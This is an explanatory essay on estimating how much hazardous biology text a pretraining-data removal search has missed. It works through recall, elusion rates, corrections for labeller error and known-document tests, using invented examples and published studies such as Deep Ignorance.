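# How to estimate what a search for hazardous training data has missed

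## What a removal search does and why its misses are hard to count

A pretraining corpus is the text a large language model learns from before its developers adapt it to any particular use. Most of it comes from the web. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about the model Claude Opus 5, puts the text portion at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The listed sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as private datasets, the company's own crawler and some user conversations. Research corpora are smaller, but still far more than anyone could read. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models mainly on 409,935,485 English web documents.

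A corpus of that size contains text that developers would prefer a model not to learn from, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. Most of this text may be public. The WMDP-Bio Forget set, one collection that researchers use as a stand-in for such text, consists of 24,453 papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature.

Developers search for hazardous text either to filter it out before training or to make a trained model unlearn it. For unlearning, they collect examples of the unwanted text and use them to adjust the model so that it loses what it learned. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from Anthropic, argued for filtering because unlearning methods can struggle to remove the knowledge fully without damaging other abilities. O'Brien's team found that models trained on filtered data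 resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall the copies once people have downloaded them. The protection is partial, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt.

Both purposes depend on finding the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering as an effective measure against some unwanted capabilities, and filtering errors as one of its difficulties. A search can remove harmless text or leave hazardous text in (underfiltering), and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents the trade-off between these errors as unavoidable. O'Brien's team removed roughly a tenth of their training data with little effect on most general benchmarks. In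 a companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, they wrote that this had moved them towards seeing underfiltering as the more common concern. An auditor wants to estimate how much underfiltering has happened in a given corpus.

### From keyword list to removal

A removal search is the whole procedure for choosing which documents to remove from a corpus. A detector, such as a keyword list or a classifier, is one component of that procedure. A search usually runs string matching first because it takes less compute, then applies any detectors that need a neural network only to the documents that matching turns up.

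The *Deep Ignorance* search, for example, had two stages. For the first, the team used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the Forget set and then recheck each term for relevance. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks, and these made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The rest could go on to the second stage, a classifier, which was a small neural network trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each document in chunks, and the search removed the document if any chunk scored above a threshold. Building both stages and running them over all the training data took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

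The settings make a great difference to the amount removed. In the strictest version the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list had caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. With the classifier in place and its threshold at 0.5, the search removed 0.94%, or about 3.9 million. Neither percentage reveals how many hazardous documents stayed behind. (Some newer work removes single tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), this reduced unwanted capabilities equally, at a lower cost to the wanted ones. The counting problem is the same, with tokens as the unit.)

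When detectors run in sequence, the search misses any hazardous document that any one of them misses. If a term list comes before a classifier, for example, a hazardous document without the listed terms never reaches the classifier. The alternative is to run the detectors side by side and remove whatever any of them flags. Chen and colleagues tried this by adding a match against a list of dangerous named entities to their classifier, and found no consistent improvement. They suggested that the classifier was already catching much of what the list would have caught.

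### A corpus with known contents

Suppose a corpus holds 400 million documents, of which 50,000 are hazardous. These numbers are invented, and the auditor does not know them. Detector A, a keyword list, catches 30,000 of the hazardous documents. Detector B, a classifier, catches 24,000, including 18,000 that A also catches. The search runs A and B side by side and removes the 4 million documents that either one flags. Of these, 36,000 are hazardous: 12,000 caught only by A, 6,000 only by B, and 18,000 by both.

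That leaves 14,000 hazardous documents in the corpus. A or B could have caught 4,000 of them but happened not to. Neither could have caught the other 10,000, perhaps because they are in an unusual format or in a language that neither the keyword list nor the classifier's training examples cover. Real searches also have such blind spots. O'Brien and colleagues warned that their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, while the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They had a model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training set, but this helps only with formats that someone has thought of.

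The removed set is the documents the search takes out, and the remaining pool is the documents it leaves. N0 is the number of documents in the remaining pool. A miss is a hazardous document in that pool.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed set | 36,000 | 3,964,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Remaining pool | 14,000 (the misses) | 395,986,000 | 396,000,000 (N0) |
| Whole corpus | 50,000 | 399,950,000 | 400,000,000 |

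Four ratios from this table carry most of the argument about how well a search has done.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of all hazardous documents that the search removed | 36,000 / 50,000 = 72% |
| Precision | share of the removed set that is hazardous | 36,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.9% |
| Prevalence | share of the whole corpus that is hazardous | 50,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
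| Elusion rate | share of the remaining pool that is hazardous | 14,000 / 396,000,000 = 0.0035%, or about 1 in 28,300 |

A alone has a recall of 60%, and B alone has 48%. The developer removed everything that either one flagged, which raised recall to 72%. Removing only what both flagged would have given 36% and a smaller removed set. More than 99% of the text removed is harmless, but that harmless text makes up only 1% of the corpus.

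### What reading can settle

The auditor knows the right-hand column of the first table exactly, because counting documents takes no judgment. Filling in the hazardous column requires reading the documents, and the top two rows need vastly different amounts of reading.

Precision is easy to estimate because the auditor can sample directly from the removed set. If the auditor draws 10,000 documents at random from that set and reads them, about 90 will be hazardous, and in 95 draws out of 100 the count will fall within about 19 of that. Scaled up to the full 4 million, this gives an estimate of 36,000 hazardous documents, give or take about 7,400. That margin does not account for any documents the auditor mislabels.

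Recall has the same numerator, the 36,000 hazardous documents in the removed set, but its denominator is the number of hazardous documents in the whole corpus, including those that no detector flagged. An auditor who read all 4 million removed documents without error would know the numerator exactly, but not whether it was nearly all of the hazardous documents or a small part of them. To find out, the auditor would also need to know how many hazardous documents are in the remaining pool, where a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain none about seven times in ten.

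In their post, Chen and colleagues report an easy check. They read samples of the documents their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the content they wanted to remove. This suggests that the classifier's precision is good, but they would have found the same thing if it had missed half of the hazardous text in the corpus, or nine tenths. Researchers do publish recall figures, such as the 98% O'Brien and colleagues reported for their keyword list, but they measure recall on labelled test sets, where the number of hazardous documents is already known.

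### Clean pools and poor recall

A developer could use the invented search's elusion rate to say, truthfully, that 99.9965% of the remaining documents are free of hazardous material. That figure is high almost entirely because hazardous documents were rare before the search. Only one document in 8,000 was hazardous, so 99.9875% of documents would be free of hazardous material even if the search had removed nothing.

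The link between the measures is simple to write down. If *e* is the elusion rate, *p* the prevalence and *N* the size of the whole corpus, the misses number *e* × N0 and the hazardous documents number *p* × *N*, so

recall = 1 − (*e* × N0) / (*p* × *N*).

When the search removes only a small part of the corpus, N0 and *N* are nearly equal, so recall is close to 1 − *e*/*p*. In the invented corpus that is 1 − 0.0035/0.0125, or 72%. An elusion rate is therefore low or high only relative to the prevalence, which the auditor does not know either.

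For more common kinds of harmful text, a similar elusion rate can go with much higher recall. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classified between 2.1% and 4.1% of the pages in web corpora as toxic, a label that covered harms such as hate, sexual content and self-harm, but not weapons. At a prevalence of 2%, a corpus of 400 million documents would hold 8 million toxic ones. A search that missed 14,000 of them would have a recall of 99.8%, but its elusion rate would be nearly the same as in the invented corpus, where recall was 72%. Weapons-relevant science is probably much rarer than toxic text, though how rare is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such precise knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents.

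Rarity also makes recall very sensitive to small errors in the elusion rate. Assuming the removed set contains 36,000 hazardous documents, if one in 100,000 documents in the remaining pool were hazardous, there would be 3,960 misses and recall would be 90%. If one in 10,000 were hazardous, there would be 39,600 misses and recall would be 48%. An auditor therefore has to distinguish a pool that is 99.999% clean from one that is 99.99% clean to tell whether the search found most of the hazardous documents or less than half.

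### What developers disclose

Outsiders seldom get enough information to estimate what a search missed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given "precise details" of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged its success. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper, attributed this lack of detail to competition and worry about copyright. O'Brien's team published far more about their own search, but as a precaution they withheld the documents it had removed.

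Anthropic's research post gives more detail than most. In it, Chen and colleagues describe six kinds of classifier and report that the one they chose had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94. They measured this on documents that a language model had written for the test, so the score does not estimate what the classifier missed in the real corpus.

Disclosures from the autumn of 2026 show little change. The passage on training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but gives no figures. Other developers may report more in their cards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in general terms the automated filtering of sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to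 future work.

European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the requirement was not designed for finding hazardous data. Its stated goal is transparency about training data so that people can exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The official template has a section for a narrative description of the measures taken against illegal content, and the European Commission will not audit the content itself, according to a legal briefing (Mondaq, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*). Anthropic's entry for Claude Opus 5 is one sentence that mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Researchers at Trinity College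 Dublin evaluated 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information (AI Accountability Lab, *GPAI Training Transparency*). Even a thorough answer might not help an auditor looking for hazardous biology, because published virology papers are legal and a provider could fill in the section without mentioning them.

The most informative recent disclosure comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which announced in October 2026 that it had removed security-related data from two stages of training before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks in an internal test of writing working exploits, while the released model solved 81.0%. Few developers publish such a comparison, and this one shows that the removal had some effect. But it doesn't measure how much of the security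 text the search found. The search could have missed a good deal of it, or it could have found nearly all of it and the score still fallen by only 9.5 points, if the model can learn much of the skill from ordinary code.

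## Deciding what counts as hazardous and checking the labels

The invented corpus is assumed to contain 50,000 hazardous documents. In a real corpus, that number depends on how the auditor defines "hazardous", what the auditor counts, and the error rate of the labeller, the person or model that decides whether a sampled document is hazardous. Any of these can change the estimated recall a lot, even if the search stays the same.

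### The written definition

Some documents are easy to classify. Instructions for obtaining a live, dangerous pathogen are hazardous, and a school lesson about cells is not. Much of the relevant science lies between these and is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge helps some people develop treatments and could help others cause harm. In *BioTIER*, a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line" and sort the field into three tiers. The narrowest, which they would keep out of training data altogether, covers subjects such as acquiring high-risk pathogens and evading the screening of DNA orders. The middle tier holds dual-use research of concern, such as general methods for engineering viruses, which they would reserve for models with controlled access. The broadest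 tier is biology that any model should discuss, including well-known facts about risky subjects.

An auditor still has to choose where hazardous begins, and that choice affects recall. Suppose the 50,000 hazardous documents all belong to the narrowest tier and the search removed 36,000 of them, for a recall of 72%. Including the middle tier might add 150,000 documents, of which the search removed 60,000. Recall would then be 96,000 out of 200,000, or 48%, even though the search had removed the same documents.

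Definitions also differ in which features of a document the labeller must judge. Mendu and colleagues separated web pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it, and their labelling prompt performed worst on news reports that repeated hateful statements. Intent is a poor guide to how hazardous weapons-relevant science is, since a well-meant virology paper could be more useful to an attacker than an angry manifesto. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous science questions, rates each question by how strictly international rules control the substance and how close the question comes to asking for a weapon. A fixed table turns the two ratings into a severity level from 1 to 5, and ambiguous cases get the higher level. A purely defensive question always gets level 1, even if it is about the most tightly controlled agents. That rule would not work for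 a corpus, where a paper written for defensive reasons can contain the same methods as any other.

The auditor should settle all this before looking at the audit sample. The guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) require both the search and the audit rule to be fixed before anyone examines the labels. The paper's mathematics also assumes that each document has a fixed status that a labeller can check, which is doubtful for borderline documents. Hazardous documents are so rare in the remaining pool that a sample may contain only three or four, and a single borderline decision would then change the estimate by a quarter or more. An auditor who makes that decision after seeing the total can unintentionally choose the result. Mendu's team revised their guidelines after their experts discussed disagreements, which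 makes sense when building a test set. An auditor can do the same with a pilot sample, then fix the guidelines and draw a new sample for the audit.

### Documents, passages and facts

Documents are the easiest unit to count, but a long and mostly harmless document can contain one hazardous paragraph, and models can learn from such fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. An auditor could count passages or tokens instead. Even that count would only approximate what the developer wants to remove, because some text improves a capability without containing any of the knowledge a labeller would look for.

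A developer probably cares most about whether a particular piece of knowledge is gone, and the share of documents removed can be a poor measure of that. Suppose 1,000 documents in a small corpus each describe one of ten hazardous procedures, and one of those procedures comes from an article that hundreds of sites have reposted.

| | Documents | Removed by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure 1 (the reposted article) | 910 | 910 |
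| Procedure 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Procedures 3 to 10 together | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 |

Recall is 92% by document but 20% by fact, because the documents the search missed still describe eight of the ten procedures. A search that left only one copy of each procedure would have a recall of 99% by document and zero by fact. Recall by fact can also be the higher of the two. If the search had missed every copy of the reposted article and nothing else, its recall would have been 9% by document and 90% by fact.

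Copying on this scale is normal on the web. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, exact matching removed 66% of the documents, and a search for near-copies then cut the remaining 12.7 billion to 9.8 billion. *K2-V2* (2025) reports clusters of 1,000 or more near-copies. Pages on a single topic can be even more repetitive. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) started with manufacturing pages from FineWeb, a web corpus whose snapshots had each been deduplicated, and still removed about 80% of the pages because they were near-copies of others or very similar in meaning.

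Developers usually deduplicate before training, but their tools miss some copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, notes that a clean transcription and an error-filled scan of the same book can share too few word sequences to be matched. Its matching step also had only a 77% chance of pairing two documents whose five-word sequences overlapped by 80%.

If the auditor can find the copies, a simple way to count distinct texts is to weight each sampled hazardous document by 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of copies in the remaining pool, including itself. The *k* copies then add up to one text. Counting distinct facts is harder, because two scientists can describe the same method in unrelated words and only an expert would notice. Random samples of documents are also more likely to include widely copied facts. In the table, a randomly chosen document is 91 times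 as likely to contain procedure 1 as procedure 2. An auditor who samples documents can therefore estimate recall by document, but may learn almost nothing about knowledge that appears in only a few places.

### Weighting by severity

Plain recall counts every miss equally. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 hazardous documents are far more dangerous than the others, and the search caught only 100 of them. Recall is still 72%, but weighted recall is 70% if each of the 500 counts five times as much as an ordinary hazardous document, and 46% if each counts a hundred times as much. Li's team use their severity level as a multiplier, so a question at level 5 counts five times as much as one at level 1, but no measurement can establish that five is the right number.

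Reporting recall separately for each level is more informative. Here, recall is 20% for the worst documents and 72.5% for the rest. But the worst documents are also the hardest to find in a sample, since the 400 that the search missed are about one in a million of the documents in the remaining pool.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

Because hazardous documents are so rare, an auditor may need labels for hundreds of thousands of documents or more, and in practice a language model will have to supply most of them. Two numbers describe the model's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous documents it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless documents it leaves unflagged.

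The flagged documents are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

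This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose the auditor draws 1 million documents at random from the remaining pool of the invented corpus. About 35 of them are hazardous. A labeller with 90% sensitivity flags about 32 of these. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also flags one in a thousand of the harmless documents, or about 1,000. About 97% of the 1,032 flags are therefore wrong. An auditor who counted every flagged document as hazardous would estimate 409,000 misses in the whole pool instead of 14,000, and a recall of 8% instead of 72%.

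The correction recovers the right answer on average:

(0.001032 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000032 / 0.899, or about 35 per million.

Any single sample is another matter. The number of flags varies by chance, with a margin of about 63 either way in 95 samples out of 100, so the corrected figure is 35 give or take 70. That is the margin when the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice the auditor has to estimate both from a calibration set, which is a collection of documents whose true labels experts have supplied. Lee's team give the variance of the corrected estimate as

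[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

where *f* is the observed rate, *t* the true rate, *s* the sensitivity, *c* the specificity, *n* the number of documents the model labelled, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of harmless and hazardous documents in the calibration set. When *t* is tiny, the last term nearly vanishes and the middle one dominates. With 10,000 harmless calibration documents, the estimate becomes 35 give or take about 690.

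A small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate greatly, because the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. An auditor who assumed a specificity of 99.9% would estimate 147 misses per million if the true value were 99.89%, and minus 76 per million if it were 99.91%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 10 per million, the auditor would need about 38 million documents already known to be harmless.

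Negative estimates occur in published work. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 1 minus the specificity (3.2% for its classifier). With that classifier and 35 misses per million, the observed rate would be almost exactly 3.2%, and chance would determine whether the auditor reported zero.

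A labeller that flags very little causes the opposite difficulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked automated transactions and caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of cases the model flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the labeller does little better than guessing, because the denominator is close to zero when sensitivity plus specificity is barely above 1.

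### What expert review of the flags repairs

One remedy is to have experts read the 1,032 flagged documents. If they judge correctly, they discard the 1,000 false alarms and keep the 32 hazardous documents. The auditor then no longer needs to know the specificity, and the chance variation falls to about 11 documents either way.

But the experts never see the three or four hazardous documents that the model failed to flag among the other 999,000. A random check of 10,000 of those would find one only about 3% of the time. The auditor can estimate the total by dividing the 32 hazardous documents found by the model's sensitivity (32 / 0.9 is about 35), but the sensitivity has to be measured separately, because the expert review can't show whether the model caught 90% of the hazardous documents or only half.

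The labeller's sensitivity is also likely to be lower in the remaining pool than on a test set, because the pool contains the hazardous documents that the detectors missed. Of the 14,000 misses in the invented corpus, 10,000 are in formats or languages that neither detector could handle. Suppose the labeller has some of the same weaknesses and flags only 20% of these 10,000, but 90% of the other 4,000. It then flags 5,600 of the 14,000 misses, a sensitivity of 40%. An auditor who divided 5,600 by 0.9 would estimate about 6,200 misses and a recall of 85%, when the true recall is 72%. A labeller that works differently from the detectors should reduce this error, though the auditor cannot easily check that it has.

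Experts may also defer to the model. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that displaying the model's verdict on the labelling form, as it did, pulls human labels towards that verdict. Auditors can hide the verdict and mix some unflagged documents in with the flagged ones.

### Combining many model labels with a few expert labels

In prediction-powered inference, the model labels everything in a large sample, and experts label a small random part of it. The estimated rate of hazardous data is the share the model flags plus the average of the expert's label minus the model's label in the part both labeled. False alarms therefore lower the estimate, and missed hazards raise it. The auditor doesn't need to estimate the model's sensitivity or specificity.

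Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that a poor model does not bias the result as long as the expert-labelled documents are a random selection. The labelling model must also not have been trained on those documents, since this would make its errors look smaller than they are and the margins of error too narrow. They add that the method is not automatically more precise than using the expert labels alone.

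The estimate is much less precise for very rare hazards. If experts read 10,000 of the million documents, they find nothing hazardous about seven times in ten. The model will have flagged about 10 of the 10,000, nearly all wrongly, but the number could easily be 7 or 13. If the experts find nothing and the model flagged 7, the estimate is 1,032 − 700 = 332 misses per million. If it flagged 13, the estimate is −268. The extra model labels add noise from false alarms and very little information about hazards.

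Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas that quantify this. With the figures above, the basic method has about 29 times the variance of the 10,000 expert labels alone. An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The best weight here is about 0.03, so the model contributes very little, and the variance is only 3% lower than with the expert labels alone. The same model would be far more useful if hazardous text were common. If 3% of documents were hazardous, PPI++ would cut the variance by about 86%, equivalent to having seven times as many expert labels. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its flags would be right 97% of the time at that higher rate, compared with 3% of the time with the figures above.

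The better correction depends partly on where the expert labels come from. Chen's team prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee's team object that it becomes biased if the expert-labelled documents differ in composition from the sample under audit, while Rogan-Gladen stays accurate if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An auditor with access to the remaining pool can avoid this bias by choosing the documents for expert review at random from that pool. The margins of error for both methods usually rely on large-sample approximations, which are unreliable when the experts have found one hazardous document or none. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Pro-Active Inference* that the variance estimate for a related method could be too low when labels were limited, and they added a correction.

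### How well experts and models agree

All of these corrections assume the expert's label is correct, but experts disagree about hazard, particularly when they have to give one overall judgment. Li's team had three doctoral researchers in the relevant fields rate 173 dangerous science questions together with a model's answers. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.57 for a single overall harm score, but 0.81 for how workable the answer was and 0.77 for how much it added to what is publicly available. A score combining those two ratings reached 0.83. The team concluded that the experts had been weighing these considerations differently when giving an overall score. An auditor's guidelines could likewise replace "is this hazardous?" with narrower questions and a fixed rule for combining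 the answers.

Models also did better with narrower questions. When Li's team asked a model directly for an overall score, its agreement with the experts' combined score was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A method that used checklists and web searches raised this to 0.77. The direct scores also barely changed when the team altered critical values in an answer so that the procedure it described would no longer work, which suggests that the model was responding more to the answer's topic than to its content.

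On the more mechanical task of assigning severity levels from the table, a committee of three frontier models matched the experts on 91% of 360 questions and was never off by more than one level. This is encouraging for a definition that works like a lookup table. But an auditor of a large corpus needs to know whether a labeller's specificity is 99.9% or 99.5%, and 360 items are far too few to show this. The items were also benchmark questions, which differ from the mixed contents of web pages.

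Mendu's team labeled web pages, but for harms such as hate and self-harm. Two experienced reviewers labeled 491 pages, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages with a prompt the team had tuned for it, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Three other models found between 3% and 55% with the same prompt, so an auditor who changes the model has to measure sensitivity again. The 79% may be too high, because the team drew most of the candidate pages from about 50,000 that a model had picked out of a million using an earlier prompt. Harmful pages missed at that stage had little chance of entering the test.

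### What the labels cost

Labelling with a model is cheap enough to do at scale, and Mendu's team used GPT-4o to label 3 million pages. The cost depends on the length of the documents and the price of the model, which varies widely. Suppose there are 300,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, including the instructions, and the model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Reading the documents costs $600, and writing a 100-token label for each adds $150. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, the total rises to $2,250. A model ten times as expensive would raise it to $22,500, and having three such models label every document would triple that.

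Expert time can easily cost more. Li's experts spent an average of 1.47 hours on each item, partly because they had to work out in writing whether the procedure would succeed. At that pace, reading the 1,032 documents flagged in the million-document sample would take about 1,500 hours, though simpler decisions would go faster. The number of flags depends almost entirely on the labeller's specificity. A cheaper labeller with 99% specificity would flag about 10,000 documents instead of 1,000, so an auditor may save money by paying for a better model, or by having a second model recheck the flags before experts read them. The second model will also wrongly clear some hazardous documents, and the auditor has to count those as misses when estimating sensitivity.

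## Testing the search on documents known to be hazardous

Labelling takes a lot of work mainly because almost every document in the remaining pool is harmless. A known-document test avoids this work because nobody has to read anything from the corpus. Instead, the auditor collects documents that experts have already judged hazardous, runs the removal search on them and counts how many it flags. If it flags 97 out of 100, the estimated recall is 97%. A developer can repeat the test whenever the search changes.

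To test the search, an auditor can hold back part of a labelled collection of papers or have a language model write hazardous documents. The auditor can also plant known documents in the corpus before the search runs, or paraphrase and translate documents that the search already catches. The calculation is the same for all of these methods.

### How many documents the test needs

Let *R* be the search's true recall. If the test documents are an independent random draw from all the hazardous documents in the corpus, the search catches all *n* of them with probability *R*ⁿ. At 95% recall, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, and it is smaller at any lower recall. An auditor who sees 59 out of 59 can therefore state with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. To state with the same confidence that recall is at least 99%, the auditor needs to see 299 out of 299,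 because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

In general, the auditor needs *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*), which is roughly 3 / (1 − *R*). If the search misses some of the documents, the auditor needs a larger test to support the same claim:

| Test documents missed | Needed for 95% recall | Needed for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor has to fix the size of the test in advance, because adding documents until the result looks good enough invalidates the confidence level. The documents also have to be independent, since 59 copies of one article provide little more evidence than a single copy. And the developer must not have used them to build the search. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that once a developer has read the misses from a failed test and added keywords to catch them, those documents can guide the design but can't be used to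 certify the result.

The test is attractive because the number of documents it needs doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Fifty-nine are enough whether the corpus holds a million documents or 400 million. But the test is valid only if those fifty-nine were drawn at random, and its result doesn't show whether they were.

### What a random draw requires

Every hazardous document in the corpus must have the same chance of being included in the test. In the invented corpus, the search removed 36,000 of the 40,000 hazardous documents that its detectors could have caught, and none of the 10,000 in their blind spots. Documents that experts already know about will probably resemble the 40,000, because experts find documents in ordinary formats and in languages they can read. A test drawn only from the 40,000 would give an average recall of 90%, but the true recall across all 50,000 is 72%.

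A bigger test would only make the auditor more confident of an estimate that is 18 points too high. With 300 documents, the search would catch about 270, and the auditor would state with 95% confidence that recall is at least 87%. With 10,000 documents, the stated minimum would rise to about 89.5%.

The error is easy to write down. If the test represents a share *w* of the hazardous documents, and the search has recall *a* on those and *b* on the rest, then

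recall = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

In this example, recall is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0, or 72%. If the unrepresented documents made up 5% of the total instead of 20%, and the search still caught none of them, recall would be 85.5%. If they made up half, it would be 45%. The test result would be 90% in all three cases, because the test estimates only *a*.

The removed set is the worst source of test documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explicitly exclude it because the search has caught every document in it, so measured recall would be 100%. An auditor can make a similar mistake that is harder to notice by gathering test documents with a keyword search much like the developer's own, or by asking experts to label only the pages that a classifier has scored highly.

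The direct way to meet the condition is to sample the whole corpus at random, label the sample and keep the hazardous documents for the test. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had a language model label 50,000 random documents from an educational web corpus, then trained a classifier on some of them and tested it on others. When they removed the highest-scoring documents, totalling 20% of the corpus's tokens, they caught 99% of the medical documents in the test set, but fewer than half of the documents removed were medical. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

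This recall estimate is much better than most, but the labelling model's mistakes affect it. The 99% is a share of the documents that the model labelled medical, and the model had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand. If the model missed the same unusual documents as the classifier, the true recall would be lower. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say their recall bounds for known documents need further assumptions when the labels contain errors, because the errors change which documents enter the test.

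The method was practical because medical text is common. The published figures imply that it makes up roughly 9% of that corpus, so 50,000 random documents would include about 4,500 medical ones. A sample of the same size from the invented corpus would include about six hazardous documents. Finding 59 would require labelling about 472,000 documents, and finding 299 would require labelling about 2.4 million.

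### Testing a keyword list on held-out papers

O'Brien and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests of a hazardous-biology search on known documents. They tested a list of 6,178 keywords drawn from the 15,231 hazardous papers in the Forget set. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers, a cut-off the team chose using a separate validation set. The list includes "viral assembly", "immunodeficient mice" and "vertebrate cells", and the search flags a document if it contains any two of the terms.

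For the test, the team held back 2,444 papers from the same collection. A small language model rewrote each one as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, which brought the total to 9,782 documents. The keyword list flagged 98.02% of them. The team kept each paper and its rewrites in the same split, so no test document was a reworded version of one that had supplied the keywords.

The result is good evidence that the list works on unseen papers from this collection. But the test papers are a poor substitute for a random sample from the web, because experts chose the whole collection and the keywords came from the same source. The rewrites vary the format, but a model that turns a virology paper into a lecture will probably keep much of its vocabulary. A hazardous forum post in plain words might not contain two terms from the list, and the test includes nothing like it. O'Brien and colleagues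 added web documents partly to reduce this problem.

The team calculated a second recall figure using those web documents. They had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 pages from the pretraining corpus, and put 1,027 of the pages it judged hazardous into the test set. Recall rose slightly, to 98.21%. However, all 75,000 pages came from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so the list was certain to catch all 1,027, and the higher figure doesn't confirm that the search works on real web text.

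The published percentages fit this exactly (the counts of flagged documents below follow from them):

| Test documents | Number | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers and their rewrites | 9,782 | 9,588 | 98.02% |
| Web pages that Llama judged hazardous | 1,027 | 1,027 | 100%, by construction |
| Both together | 10,809 | 10,615 | 98.21% |

The precision figures are consistent with this too. On the papers and rewrites, 58.28% of the flagged documents were hazardous, which implies about 6,864 false alarms. The second test set added 6,637 web pages that Llama had labelled harmless, all of which the list had flagged. Precision should then be 10,615 out of 24,116, or 44.02%, as the team reported.

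The second recall figure therefore adds no information about hazardous web pages that the keyword list missed, because no such page could enter the test. O'Brien and colleagues concluded from the two results that "the vast majority of proxy documents are likely being filtered". Proxy documents are those containing the kind of biology they had chosen to remove. Their test supports this conclusion only for scientific papers and close rewrites of them, though it may also be true of the web as a whole.

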